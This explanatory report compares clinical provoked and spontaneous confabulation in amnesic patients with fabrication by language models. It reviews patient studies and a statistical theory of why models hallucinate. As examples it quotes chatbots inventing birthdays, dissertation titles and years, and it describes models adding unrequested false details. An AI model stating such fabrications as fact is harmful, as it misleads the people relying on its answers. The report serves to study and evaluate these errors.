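# Provoked and Spontaneous Fabrication in Language Models, and How to Evaluate Both

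## The clinical distinction and what it could mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. These programs sometimes state falsehoods as fact, whether or not the user asked for the detail that turns out to be false. For example, one user asks for the birthday of an obscure person, and the model gives a made-up date. Another asks for a short history of a town and gets a mostly accurate one, but it mentions a mayor who never existed, though the user had not asked about a mayor.

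Some patients with memory loss give false answers when questioned, which doctors call provoked confabulation, while others tell false stories unasked, which they call spontaneous confabulation. Clinicians still dispute whether these are two disorders or one. The distinction matters for evaluating language models because a test that scores only answers to questions doesn't measure the false details a model adds without being asked for them.

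Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. A single reply can contain both provoked and spontaneous fabrication. When they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and added a wrong year, which the question had not asked for. Each also named a different university.

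### How a model produces text, and what counts as fabrication

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the program handles as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete. As Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, a chatbot may choose at random among the most likely tokens instead of always picking the top one, so that its prose varies as human prose does. This random choice is one way the same question can produce three different birthdays.

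The probabilities come from training. A base model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and post-training then shapes it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The resulting model has a vast set of numerical weights fitted to patterns in the training text, not a table of facts to consult. Where a fact follows no pattern, such as one person's birthday, the weights may still favour a plausible date. Some systems also search the web and add the text they find to the input, but they still generate text one token at a time.

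Pantsar and Fabry separate three ways in which a chatbot's output can go wrong: the language can be faulty, the content false, or the content offensive. Only some false content matters here. In this report, *fabrication* means a specific statement that a model presents as fact and that is false or has no basis in its sources. In tasks such as summarising, a detail that the model adds and the document lacks is therefore a fabrication even if it is true. A made-up mayor in a short story is not a fabrication, nor is a guess that the model labels as a guess, because neither is presented as fact. A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies that it does not know.

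### The medical pair and its forerunners

In medicine, confabulation is a false memory or statement that a patient produces without intending to deceive. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in amnesic patients in the late nineteenth century. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation in everyday life, describes Henry, a patient whose memory is impaired after damage to the frontal part of his brain. He says correctly that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry's confabulations are provoked, because each one answers a question. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, illustrates spontaneous confabulation with a patient who volunteers false information at the dinner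 table.

Attempts to sort such cases go back to the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 distinguished "momentary" from "fantastic" confabulations. Momentary confabulations covered a gap in memory when a reply was expected, and Bonhoeffer later spoke of confabulation out of embarrassment. Fantastic confabulations were dream-like and implausible. Berlyne returned to the distinction in 1972, adding that momentary confabulations grew out of real memories and that questions could provoke them. In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman replaced "momentary" with "provoked" and "fantastic" with "spontaneous", as Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023) recount in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*.

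That second substitution changed the meaning, because "fantastic" describes what a patient says, whereas "spontaneous" describes what led up to it, and the two need not go together. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, cite an observation from 1905 that occasional patients produce ordinary, momentary confabulations more or less unasked. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that bizarre or fantastic confabulations made up less than 5% of the total in their group's studies, counting spontaneous and provoked ones together, and that most were plausible. One of their patients, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had only come to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that he had problems too and sent him along, and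 the radiologist suspected nothing. Kopelman's distinction therefore combines two ideas, what triggers a confabulation and what it contains, and anyone who applies it to language models has to decide which they mean.

### Hallucination or confabulation

Most engineers and journalists call a model's false statements hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experience. They prefer "confabulation", by which they mean producing incorrect narrative details without recognising them as incorrect, under the influence of existing knowledge, expectations and context. They concede that this word is less familiar and less vivid. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) adds that the term is less stigmatising for people with mental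 illness, and that it need not imply a disease because healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct a memory.

The preference for "confabulation" over "hallucination" has lasted among clinicians. Vannacci (2026) argues in *Borrowing Carefully* that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also choose "confabulation" for text models, but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which turns sound into words and sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke.

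Pantsar and Fabry reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". On the theory they use, a metaphor carries features from a familiar domain to a less familiar one, and it fails if the familiar domain is unclear or the two are not alike enough. They find "confabulation" unclear because specialists have no agreed definition. Narrowing it to false memories of one's own past would make it clear, but the metaphor would still fail because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Many researchers also think that people confabulate to try to make sense of their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this. They also reject a third proposal, that chatbots produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for truth. Others defend the use of metaphor itself. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a 2025 reply by Gunkel and Coghlan,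 who point out that advocates of "bullshit" use the same human-centred language that many of them want to abolish. Gunkel and Coghlan consider "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt.

The critics are right about much of this. Smith and colleagues maintain that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, but saying that a speaker fails to recognise an error suggests that the speaker might have recognised it. They also compare language models to the left half of the brain working without the right, and human supervisors to the missing half, which extends the metaphor well beyond anything known about the software. De Boer and colleagues are more careful. They limit the comparison to observable behaviour, the filling of gaps with coherent material, and call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different.

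Whether somebody requested a statement can be established from the conversation, without attributing memory, belief or embarrassment to the speaker. The distinction between provoked and spontaneous fabrication could therefore be useful for language models even if the medical metaphor fails in every other respect. Some clinicians suspect that the two kinds have separate causes in patients, but the metaphor gives no reason to expect this in models. That would need evidence from the models themselves.

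Another practical objection to "confabulation" is that computer scientists have given it incompatible technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for false claims that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies the word to errors that persist whatever the seed or other settings. Kalai's three birthdays would count as confabulation under one usage but not the other. "Fabrication", as defined above, applies whether or not the error changes with the seed. It also covers falsehoods that a model has absorbed from its training text, which de Boer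 and colleagues would call misinformation, not confabulation. An evaluator who sees only the output usually cannot tell these two apart.

### What "unprompted" can mean

*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* defines spontaneous confabulations as those "independent from any external stimulus". By that definition, a chatbot has never produced one, because every reply follows some input. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) in effect applies this reasoning to its own experiments, in which the prompt tells a model to use a section of text that does not exist. It likens the prompt to the clinician's question and the result to provoked confabulation. If every prompt counted as a question in this sense, all fabrication by language models would be provoked, and the distinction could not be used to classify it.

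Clinicians also have trouble telling provoked confabulations from spontaneous ones. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, remark that an examiner can never be sure of not having provoked a confabulation, since being watched might be enough to prompt one. The medical literature offers three ways to distinguish the two types, and each has a possible counterpart for language models.

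One can define the two kinds *by trigger*. A fabrication is provoked if it supplies something the input asked for, and spontaneous otherwise. The test applies to each claim separately, so the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation is provoked and the wrong year beside it is spontaneous. "Input" has to mean everything the model receives: the latest message, the earlier conversation, documents, and standing instructions from the company that runs the service. If a user asked for exact dates three messages ago, that request still counts.

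A definition *by manner* goes back to the old "fantastic" category. Berlyne described spontaneous confabulations as sustained, wide-ranging and grandiose. In a model, one might look for long, elaborate and confident falsehoods. This approach is attractive because software can estimate such features. But Schnider and colleagues call such descriptions arbitrary, because the manner of a statement doesn't necessarily show whether anyone provoked it. The same mismatch occurs in language models. *The Character of Confabulation* sorts a model's replies by manner and labels 29% of them spontaneous, although every one answered a direct trivia question.

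The third option is to define spontaneous confabulation *by action*, which Berlyne also suggested and Schnider and colleagues adopted. A patient meets this definition by packing a suitcase for a trip to address parliament; merely announcing the speech is not enough. A chatbot that only writes text cannot act on its fabrications in this way, but a model that operates other software can, for instance by inventing the name of a file and then trying to open it. Such actions are worth recording because a falsehood can do more damage once a program acts on it. However, they do not show whether anyone asked for the falsehood. The user may have requested the file name, in which case a provoked fabrication led to the action.

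The best working definition for language models is based on what triggers a fabrication, mainly because triggers are much easier to identify in a model's input than in a clinical conversation. Schnider and colleagues used action as their criterion because they could not reliably count truly unprompted statements and could only establish that a patient had acted on some of them. No one can list every glance and remark that preceded a patient's story, but a model's input is a finite text that an evaluator can store, read and alter. The evaluator can remove a question, run the model again and see whether the false claim still appears. This definition also doesn't assume that volunteered falsehoods are longer or more confident than requested ones, or that they have a different cause, so experiments can test each possibility.

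### One request in four versions

Deciding whether an input "asked for" a claim still requires a rule. A workable one is to remove the claim from the reply. If the rest still does everything the input requested, the model volunteered the claim. Suppose a small town called Tarnholt never had a mayor named Edwin Crale, and a model mentions Mayor Crale in reply to each of these inputs.

| Input | What the user requested | Mayor Crale is |
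|---|---|---|
| "Who was mayor of Tarnholt in 1921?" | One particular name | Provoked |
| "Write a short history of Tarnholt with as many details as possible." | Details in quantity, of no stated kind | Provoked, but only by the demand for quantity |
| "Write a short history of Tarnholt." | Some facts, none in particular | Spontaneous |
| "Make this notice friendlier: Tarnholt library closes at five on Friday." | New wording and no new facts | Spontaneous |

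The direct question and the library notice are easy to classify. The question has no answer without Crale, so inventing him there was provoked. Adding him to the notice was spontaneous, because the notice was complete without him and could be made friendlier without mentioning a mayor.

The request for as many details as possible is harder to classify. The user did not mention mayors, but they wanted as many details as possible, and the history would have one fewer without Crale. He therefore counts as a provoked fabrication under the rule. This holds even if "possible" covers only details the model actually has, because the rule depends on whether the user asked for that sort of information. Hardly anyone who asks a factual question wants a falsehood. If only details the model had counted as requested, Kalai's birthday would not count either, since the prompt said to answer only if the model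 knew it. Still, a demand for many details is a different kind of pressure from a question about one office in one year, so it would be better to count the two separately in an evaluation.

With the plain request for a history, any single claim can be removed and a short history remains, but removing all of them leaves nothing. The rule therefore has to test claims one at a time, with the others in place. Even then, people applying the rule will disagree about some claims. A founding date is so usual in a town's history that one reader will think the request includes it, while another will say that the user never mentioned it. De Boer and colleagues note that vague or broad prompts encourage a model to fill in missing details with assumptions, so disputed claims may be common exactly where spontaneous fabrication is most likely. A study that uses such a rule should publish it and report how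 often two readers, working separately, classify a claim the same way.

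## Evidence from patients: are these two disorders or one?

Kopelman argued in *Two types of confabulation* (1987) that provoked and spontaneous confabulation have different causes. He compared how a short story was recalled by patients with Korsakoff's syndrome (a severe memory loss that usually follows heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1), patients with Alzheimer's disease, and healthy people. The patients added false details, and healthy people made similar errors after a long delay. Kopelman therefore took provoked confabulation to be a normal response to a weak memory. He attributed spontaneous confabulation to frontal lobe damage combined with memory loss.

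His explanation of provoked confabulation relies on the idea that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it. *Confabulation Bridge between Neurology and Psychiatry*, in Psychiatric Times, explains that when little of the original is left, the rebuilt version comes out distorted or wrong. Schnider (2003) notes that healthy people also confabulate when pressed for details of a holiday they remember poorly, whereas only brain damage makes people lose track of what is real at the moment.

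Everything a person says in a story recall test is a response to a request, so story recall cannot test the rest of Kopelman's theory. To find out whether provoked and spontaneous fabrication are separate disorders, researchers had to look for both in the same patients.

### Sixteen patients in Bern

If spontaneous confabulation is just the severe form of provoked confabulation, every patient who confabulates spontaneously should also give many false answers in a memory test. Patients who confabulate spontaneously but perform normally in the test would count against this view. Patients who confabulate only when tested would not, because they could be mild cases. Neuropsychologists call finding both kinds of patient a double dissociation, and they usually take it as evidence of two separate mechanisms.

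Schnider and colleagues looked for this pattern in 16 patients with severe amnesia at a rehabilitation unit in Bern. They used the California Verbal Learning Test, in which an examiner reads out a list of words five times and asks for it again after a delay. None of the patients could recall more than four words after the delay. The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, which are words a patient "recalls" that were not on the list. A group of 100 healthy people had averaged one intrusion each. Eleven of the 16 patients exceeded the normal range.

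Spontaneous confabulation was harder to measure, because an examiner's presence alone might prompt a confabulation. The researchers therefore asked only whether a patient had ever acted on a confabulation. Doctors, nurses and the examiners supplied the observations, and six patients met this criterion.

The six produced between 0 and 65 intrusions, and the other ten between 1 and 37. The groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.9). Individual patients also showed the double dissociation. A 58-year-old woman who had a brain hemorrhage from a burst artery produced no intrusions. Yet she walked into another patient's room and called it her living room, and one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed, although her children were adults. Another of the six, a man with a head injury, produced only three intrusions, which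 is also normal.

A 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car showed the opposite pattern. She produced 37 intrusions, most of which the researchers traced to other tests, some taken days earlier. But she knew the date and where she was, never confabulated in conversation and never acted on a false belief. Two other patients with about 20 intrusions each also showed no spontaneous confabulation. Schnider and colleagues concluded that provoked and spontaneous confabulation are different disorders with different mechanisms.

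### Looking for the mechanisms

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients want to fill a gap in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Schnider and colleagues tested this by mixing questions about 15 real people, places and words with questions about 15 made-up ones. The real items included Prince Charles, and the fake ones included "Princess Lolita", a place called Premont and the word "water-cove". Twelve healthy people answered 0.8 of the fake questions on average, the spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. The difference between the two patient groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.50), and nine patients answered none. Patients who answered more fake questions did not reliably produce more intrusions.

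This null result is weaker than it looks because only five of the six spontaneous confabulators took the questionnaire, and a few of them answered many fake questions while others answered none. With so few people, even a fourfold difference in averages can fail to reach significance. Only three patients answered more fake questions than any healthy person did, and two of those three had the highest intrusion counts in the study. The results show that not every confabulator fills every gap, but gap-filling may still contribute to confabulation in some patients.

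Failure to store new information did not explain confabulation either. The patients viewed long series of drawings, nonsense shapes and invented words, and indicated which items they had already seen. Several patients, including some who confabulated spontaneously, scored in the normal range, which means they had stored the new information.

One test did separate the groups. It measured whether patients could tell *when* they had seen something. In the first run, they saw a series of 120 drawings. Eight kept recurring, and patients had to say for each picture whether it had already appeared. An hour later they repeated the task with the same set of drawings, but eight different ones recurred. The examiner told them to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the second. Every picture was now familiar, so patients couldn't rely on familiarity and had to sense whether they had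 seen a picture in the last few minutes or an hour ago.

The researchers calculated a score from false alarms, where the patient wrongly reports a repetition, and hits, where the report is right:

score = (false alarms ÷ hits in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ hits in run 1)

For example, a patient with 30 hits in each run, and 3 false alarms in the first run and 18 in the second, would score 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. A high score means that pictures from the earlier run felt as if they belonged to the current one. Dividing by hits adjusts for patients who recognise few pictures or tend to say yes when unsure.

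All five spontaneous confabulators who took this test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. Scores did not correlate with intrusions. The sixth spontaneous confabulator had left before the researchers devised the test, but in another test she could not say which of two words she had learned first, although she recognised both. Schnider and colleagues proposed that spontaneous confabulators recall real pieces of their past without sensing that they are past. On this account, the woman with the suitcase remembered a time when she had a small child to feed, and the memory still felt current. Such patients don't sense a gap in their memory, so they act on what they recall as anyone would.

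Schnider's 2003 review describes a five-year follow-up of eight patients that supports this account. Those who stopped confabulating also returned to normal on the second run, while those who went on confabulating kept failing it. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) developed the idea into a theory about the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. According to this theory, when a memory has nothing to do with the present, the region flags it within about 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person consciously recognises it.

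The 1996 results suggested a different explanation for provoked confabulation. Patients with more intrusions recalled more of the word list after a delay (a correlation of 0.76) and did better at verbal fluency, the ability to produce as many words as possible under a rule. Schnider and colleagues suggested that these patients search their damaged memory widely, and so retrieve more right words and more wrong ones. They rejected the idea that a relatively good memory is itself a cause, because healthy people would then confabulate most.

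The data behind this correlation are thin. Eleven of the 16 patients recalled no words after the delay, and the four who recalled two or more were all among the five with the most intrusions. Patients who offer few words have few chances to offer a wrong one, so intrusions may partly measure how willing or able a patient is to answer. When Nahum and colleagues later repeated the comparison in another group of amnesic patients, they found no link between intrusions and recall, fluency or any other measure they tried.

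### How much the 1996 study can support

The comparison of six patients with ten could have detected only a large difference in intrusions, so P = 0.9 is not evidence that the groups were alike. The double dissociation depends instead on a few individuals and on using intrusions as the measure.

The woman with no intrusions is the clearest case of spontaneous confabulation without provoked confabulation. She was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list of words, and after the delay she recalled none of them, so it isn't surprising that she named few wrong words. But in conversation she confabulated freely about her plans for the day and the several rooms she thought she had in the building. If the researchers had measured provoked confabulation by asking about her day, she might have scored among the highest in the study.

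The criterion of action also has problems, because in effect it detects only patients who confabulate, believe what they say, are able to act on it, and do so when somebody is watching. A 53-year-old woman in the study invented unrealistic plans when asked what she would do that day, and made up a story to explain why the hospital must be in another city. The researchers did not class her as a spontaneous confabulator because she did this only in answer to questions and never acted on it. That may well be right, but she was also paralysed on her left side, which made it harder for her to act. Nahum and colleagues describe a man who for weeks told stories about being a spy and about armed soldiers landing a helicopter in his garden. He was apathetic and spent most of his time in bed, and he didn't meet the criterion either.

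Acting on a false belief does not show that the belief arose unprompted. A patient might leave for an imaginary business meeting that they first mentioned when a nurse asked about their afternoon.

The picture task gives stronger evidence. The five spontaneous confabulators had the five worst scores among 15 patients, and the chance of this is about 1 in 3,000 if group membership had nothing to do with the scores. The scores came from patients' yes-or-no answers, so they depended little on an examiner's judgement. In the later study by Nahum and colleagues, spontaneous confabulators again did much worse on a version of the task, averaging 0.52 against 0.18 for other patients. However, both studies come from Schnider's group, and ten of the patients in the later one had already taken part in the group's earlier research. Patients who act on false beliefs seem to have a specific problem telling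 past from present, but it is much less certain that this problem is independent of confabulation in answer to questions.

### Rival accounts

Several researchers before 1996 held that there is one disorder and that spontaneous confabulation is its severe form. Some built this into their definitions. Schnider and colleagues point out, for instance, that DeLuca and Cicerone called severe confabulations spontaneous and moderate ones provoked in a 1991 study. A study that sorts patients this way can't show whether the two kinds differ in anything besides severity.

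A better argument for a common origin is based on what patients say. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that most confabulations, provoked or spontaneous, consist of habits and repeated events that the patient takes for one particular event. A man who always went to work on Mondays might say that he went last Monday, whether or not anyone had asked. They trace this to a distorted awareness of one's own past, present and future, and suggest that damage in different places can distort it in different ways. On this view, we can infer little about a confabulation's cause from whether it was provoked. They also report that spontaneous confabulation can occur without orbitofrontal damage. Schnider, in contrast, says that all patients described so far with a clearly limited injury had damage in the back of that region or in areas directly connected to it. The two sides may partly be describing different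 patients, since Schnider counts only those who act on their confabulations and are disoriented.

The strategic retrieval account also attributes both kinds to one mechanism, in which a cue brings up a wrong memory and the patient then fails to check it. Nahum and colleagues describe a 2006 test of this account, in which Gilboa and colleagues asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Patients who had acted inappropriately because of their confabulations put more wrong details into the stories. This is hard to explain with Schnider's theory, because a fairy tale is not an event in the patient's life that could be mistaken for the present. The result suggests that at least some spontaneous confabulators have a broader problem with checking what they recall.

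Gilboa's group also found that the picture task did not reliably pick out spontaneous confabulators. Nahum and colleagues reply that this can happen when the patients compared differ in how severe their amnesia is. In their own study, poor recall after a delay helped to identify spontaneous confabulators, as did failure to tell past from present. Schnider's main objection to the checking theories is that they leave unexplained what the brain checks a memory against. In 2013 he added that recognising a picture as merely similar to an earlier one produces a different electrical signal in the brain from recognising that a memory does not belong to the present. This indicates that there are two kinds of check, but it doesn't show which of them fails in a given patient.

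Other results also fit a broader problem with placing memories in context. Discover magazine describes a test of three patients by Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice. One patient said he had met a woman with a bee's head at a party, and he also kept trying to leave the hospital for meetings. The confabulating patients could recognise what they had seen but could not tell where they remembered it from.

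### From two forms to four

By 2012 Schnider's own group had given up the division into two. Nahum and colleagues studied 29 amnesic patients and distinguished four forms of confabulation, one of which they saw in only one patient, the man with the spy stories. They split provoked confabulation into intrusions in a word-list test and "momentary" confabulations, which they measured by asking patients about themselves and the world.

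| Form | How they identified it | Patients affected | What went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | False words in a word-list test | 9 of 27 tested | Nothing they measured |
| Momentary | False answers to a questionnaire | 19 of 19 tested | Slow switching between tasks, answering fake questions, confusing past and present |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acting on confabulations, together with disorientation | 10 of 29 | Confusing past and present, failing to drop expectations that no longer hold |
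| Fantastic | Nonsensical, impossible stories | 1 of 29 | Severe failure on most tests |

The number of intrusions did not correlate significantly with the number of false answers to the questionnaire. The man with the spy stories gave the most false answers (21) but produced only one intrusion, while other patients produced many intrusions and gave few or no false answers. So intrusions and false answers may be largely unrelated, even though an examiner's request can provoke both. Nahum and colleagues concluded that "provoked confabulation" is of little use as a name for a mechanism. The finding also weakens the 1996 claim, because the dissociation found then was between *intrusions* and acting on false beliefs.

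The questionnaire separates spontaneous confabulators from other patients less clearly. Spontaneous confabulators gave an average of 10 false answers, compared with 5 for the others. Healthy people normally give none, but every patient who took the questionnaire gave at least one, so no patient confabulated spontaneously while answering every question normally. The nearest case was a man who acted on his confabulations and gave one false answer. Nahum and colleagues describe his case as part of a double dissociation, although one false answer is above their normal limit.

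They also reopened the question of gap-filling. Patients who answered more of the fake questions, such as the one about Princess Lolita, gave more false answers to the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.69). Nahum and colleagues take this as some support for the old idea that momentary confabulations fill gaps, whether or not the patient means to. But the correlation depends heavily on the man with the spy stories, who had the highest score on both measures. Without him, the correlation among the remaining 14 patients in the published data drops to about 0.3. The 2012 evidence for gap-filling is therefore about as fragile as the 1996 evidence against it.

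The form that Nahum and colleagues call behaviourally spontaneous had the most specific explanation. Besides the picture task, patients had to guess which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several turns and then switched to the other. After the disk failed to appear, spontaneous confabulators stuck with the old face 74% of the time, against 24% for other patients. They behaved similarly on the ward, where they kept expecting meetings and dinner guests although nobody ever came. But many of these patients also produced momentary confabulations, and Nahum and colleagues regard their condition as a special case of the momentary form with its own cause, so the two kinds overlap in their scheme.

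Neither study compared prompted with unprompted *statements*. The 1996 study compared false words in a list with false beliefs that led to action. The 2012 study added false answers to questions, but still identified the spontaneous form by what patients did. Nahum and colleagues suggest that future research should sort momentary confabulations by whether somebody provoked them. The patient evidence gives good reason to think that confabulation has more than one cause, but much less reason to think that the causes can be told apart by whether someone asked a question.

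### How clinicians measure each kind

Clinicians can test for provoked confabulation with a fixed set of questions. The 2012 study used an early form of Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, which covers general knowledge, facts about the patient's own life, particular events, and orientation in time and place. It also includes questions whose right answer is "I don't know", such as what the patient did on an ordinary day many years ago. Scoring each type of question separately shows which types a patient confabulates on. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a man with a near-average IQ of 90 who confabulated most about particular events and also gave false answers where he should have said he didn't know. *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, which gave 42 people a similar interview, also found that most of their confabulations concerned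 personal events.

The examiner needs to know the right answers, which is difficult when the questions are about a patient's private life. Dalla Barba and La Corte give the example of a patient who said that her illness had begun with a sore throat that kept her home from school, and that her mother had called the doctor. The patient was 67, but the same answer might have been true if she had been a schoolgirl.

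Scores from such a battery also partly measure disorientation, because some of its questions ask for the date or the place. Nahum and colleagues use disorientation as one of the signs of behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. When they left out the questions about date and place, the difference between spontaneous confabulators and other patients was no longer significant, so part of the apparent link between the two kinds of confabulation came from measuring disorientation twice.

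To identify spontaneous confabulation, clinicians rely on people who see the patient every day. According to *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, clinicians mostly learn of it from the patient's history. The Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List makes this more systematic. Professional caregivers use their observations to fill in its 20 items, which cover spontaneous confabulation, provoked confabulation, and memory and orientation. Its developers first tried it with 28 Korsakoff patients and 24 heavy drinkers with milder cognitive problems.

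Caregivers can notice stories that a patient tells outside test sessions, and they often know enough to recognise them as false. But their ratings depend on what they happen to see and remember. Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies (2018), in *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, say that observational measures of confabulation lack norms, so a clinician can't compare a score with what is usual in the general population. Only two of the 43 studies of tests for alcohol-related impairment that they examined in detail reported how well different raters agreed.

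Some studies combine the two approaches. *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer's Disease*, for example, measured provoked confabulation in 27 patients with questions and spontaneous confabulation with a scale that nurses and doctors filled in. Patients who confabulated more were less able to re-experience memories together with their original context. But this design makes it hard to tell whether the two kinds of confabulation differ. One score comes from a short interview with known questions and the other from staff impressions over a longer period, so the scores could diverge even if both kinds had the same cause.

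The Nijmegen-Venray list removes some of this difficulty by having the same caregivers rate both kinds of confabulation. This adds a risk in the other direction, because a nurse who thinks of a patient as a confabulator may rate both highly. The nurse also has to judge whether anything prompted a story, often without having heard the conversation before it.

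## Theory: why a model trained on text states falsehoods, asked or unasked

A mathematical theory of how language models learn partly answers whether their provoked and spontaneous fabrications have a common cause, which studies of patients cannot show. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom worked at OpenAI, presented the theory in the 2025 preprint that contains the birthday example. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that learning to predict text leads a base model to state falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and that models continue to do so after post-training because most tests reward guessing.

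### From writing text to judging it

A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using the base model as a classifier. Their test consists of plausible statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are false and picked at random. The classifier labels a statement valid if the base model would write it with a probability above one divided by the number of possible false statements, and invalid otherwise. For a birthday, this threshold is 1/364, since 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

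They prove that for any base model:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (number of valid outputs ÷ number of false outputs) − miscalibration

The rate of false output is the probability that a text written by the model contains a falsehood. The judge's error rate is the share of test statements that it labels wrongly. The ratio of valid to false outputs is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Miscalibration is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the threshold and the same share of real text.

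The proof covers the two mistakes a judge can make. The judge accepts a false statement when the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold, which means the model will sometimes write it. The judge can also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. In a calibrated model, most of the missing probability goes to false statements, because they far outnumber the true ones.

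For example, a model that never saw a person's birthday in training might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. At 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. It classifies every false date correctly but misclassifies the true one, so its error rate is one half. Miscalibration is zero here, so the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

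A program that always replied "I don't know" would never err, and neither would one that only recited an error-free training text. But both would be bad at predicting new text, which is what base models are trained to do. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Post-training has other goals and can bring the mismatch back. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

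### With and without a question

The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) dealt only with models that write without a prompt, and assumed at most one fact per document. The later work also proves the bound for models given prompts. It averages the errors over all the prompts a model might receive and treats the empty prompt as a special case.

None of the theorem's terms depends on whether anyone asked the model a question, so the same theorem covers both spontaneous fabrications in unprompted text and provoked ones in answers. Kalai and colleagues do not discuss the clinical distinction between the two, but their result implies that a base model is under the same statistical pressure to fabricate in either case.

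Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors come from fitting the model to the distribution of real text, so they can occur even when the prompt doesn't force the model to state a fact. A prompt like "Adam Kalai was born on" does force it to, because almost any natural continuation is a date. But a model that chose its own subjects would still write about birthdays, because people do, and would still get some of them wrong.

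The same pressure can still produce different numbers of errors, because the bound is only a minimum and a prompt can raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true continuation, and they expect more errors when prompts differ from the training text. A question also determines which fact the model needs. An unprompted base model mentions people about as often as its training text does, whereas a user can ask about someone very obscure.

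### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It depends on the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once so far to estimate the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new. If many items have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet.

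Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model states birthdays for such people at about that rate, and each time it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. So about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of the birthdays it states are wrong.

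The proven minimum is slightly lower, because it allows for chance in the training sample:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is about 19% with a billion examples but about 8% with a million.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On a question it has not seen, it abstains as often as the source of the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model copies how often people admit ignorance, but the gaps in its knowledge are different from theirs.

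The theory fits some cases better than others. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound allows an error rate of zero, and models do rarely get them wrong. But models are notorious for inventing references, and the theory does not explain this well. Books and articles are not rare facts, since publishers, libraries and authors' own web pages all list them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. Rare facts are therefore one source of fabrication among several.

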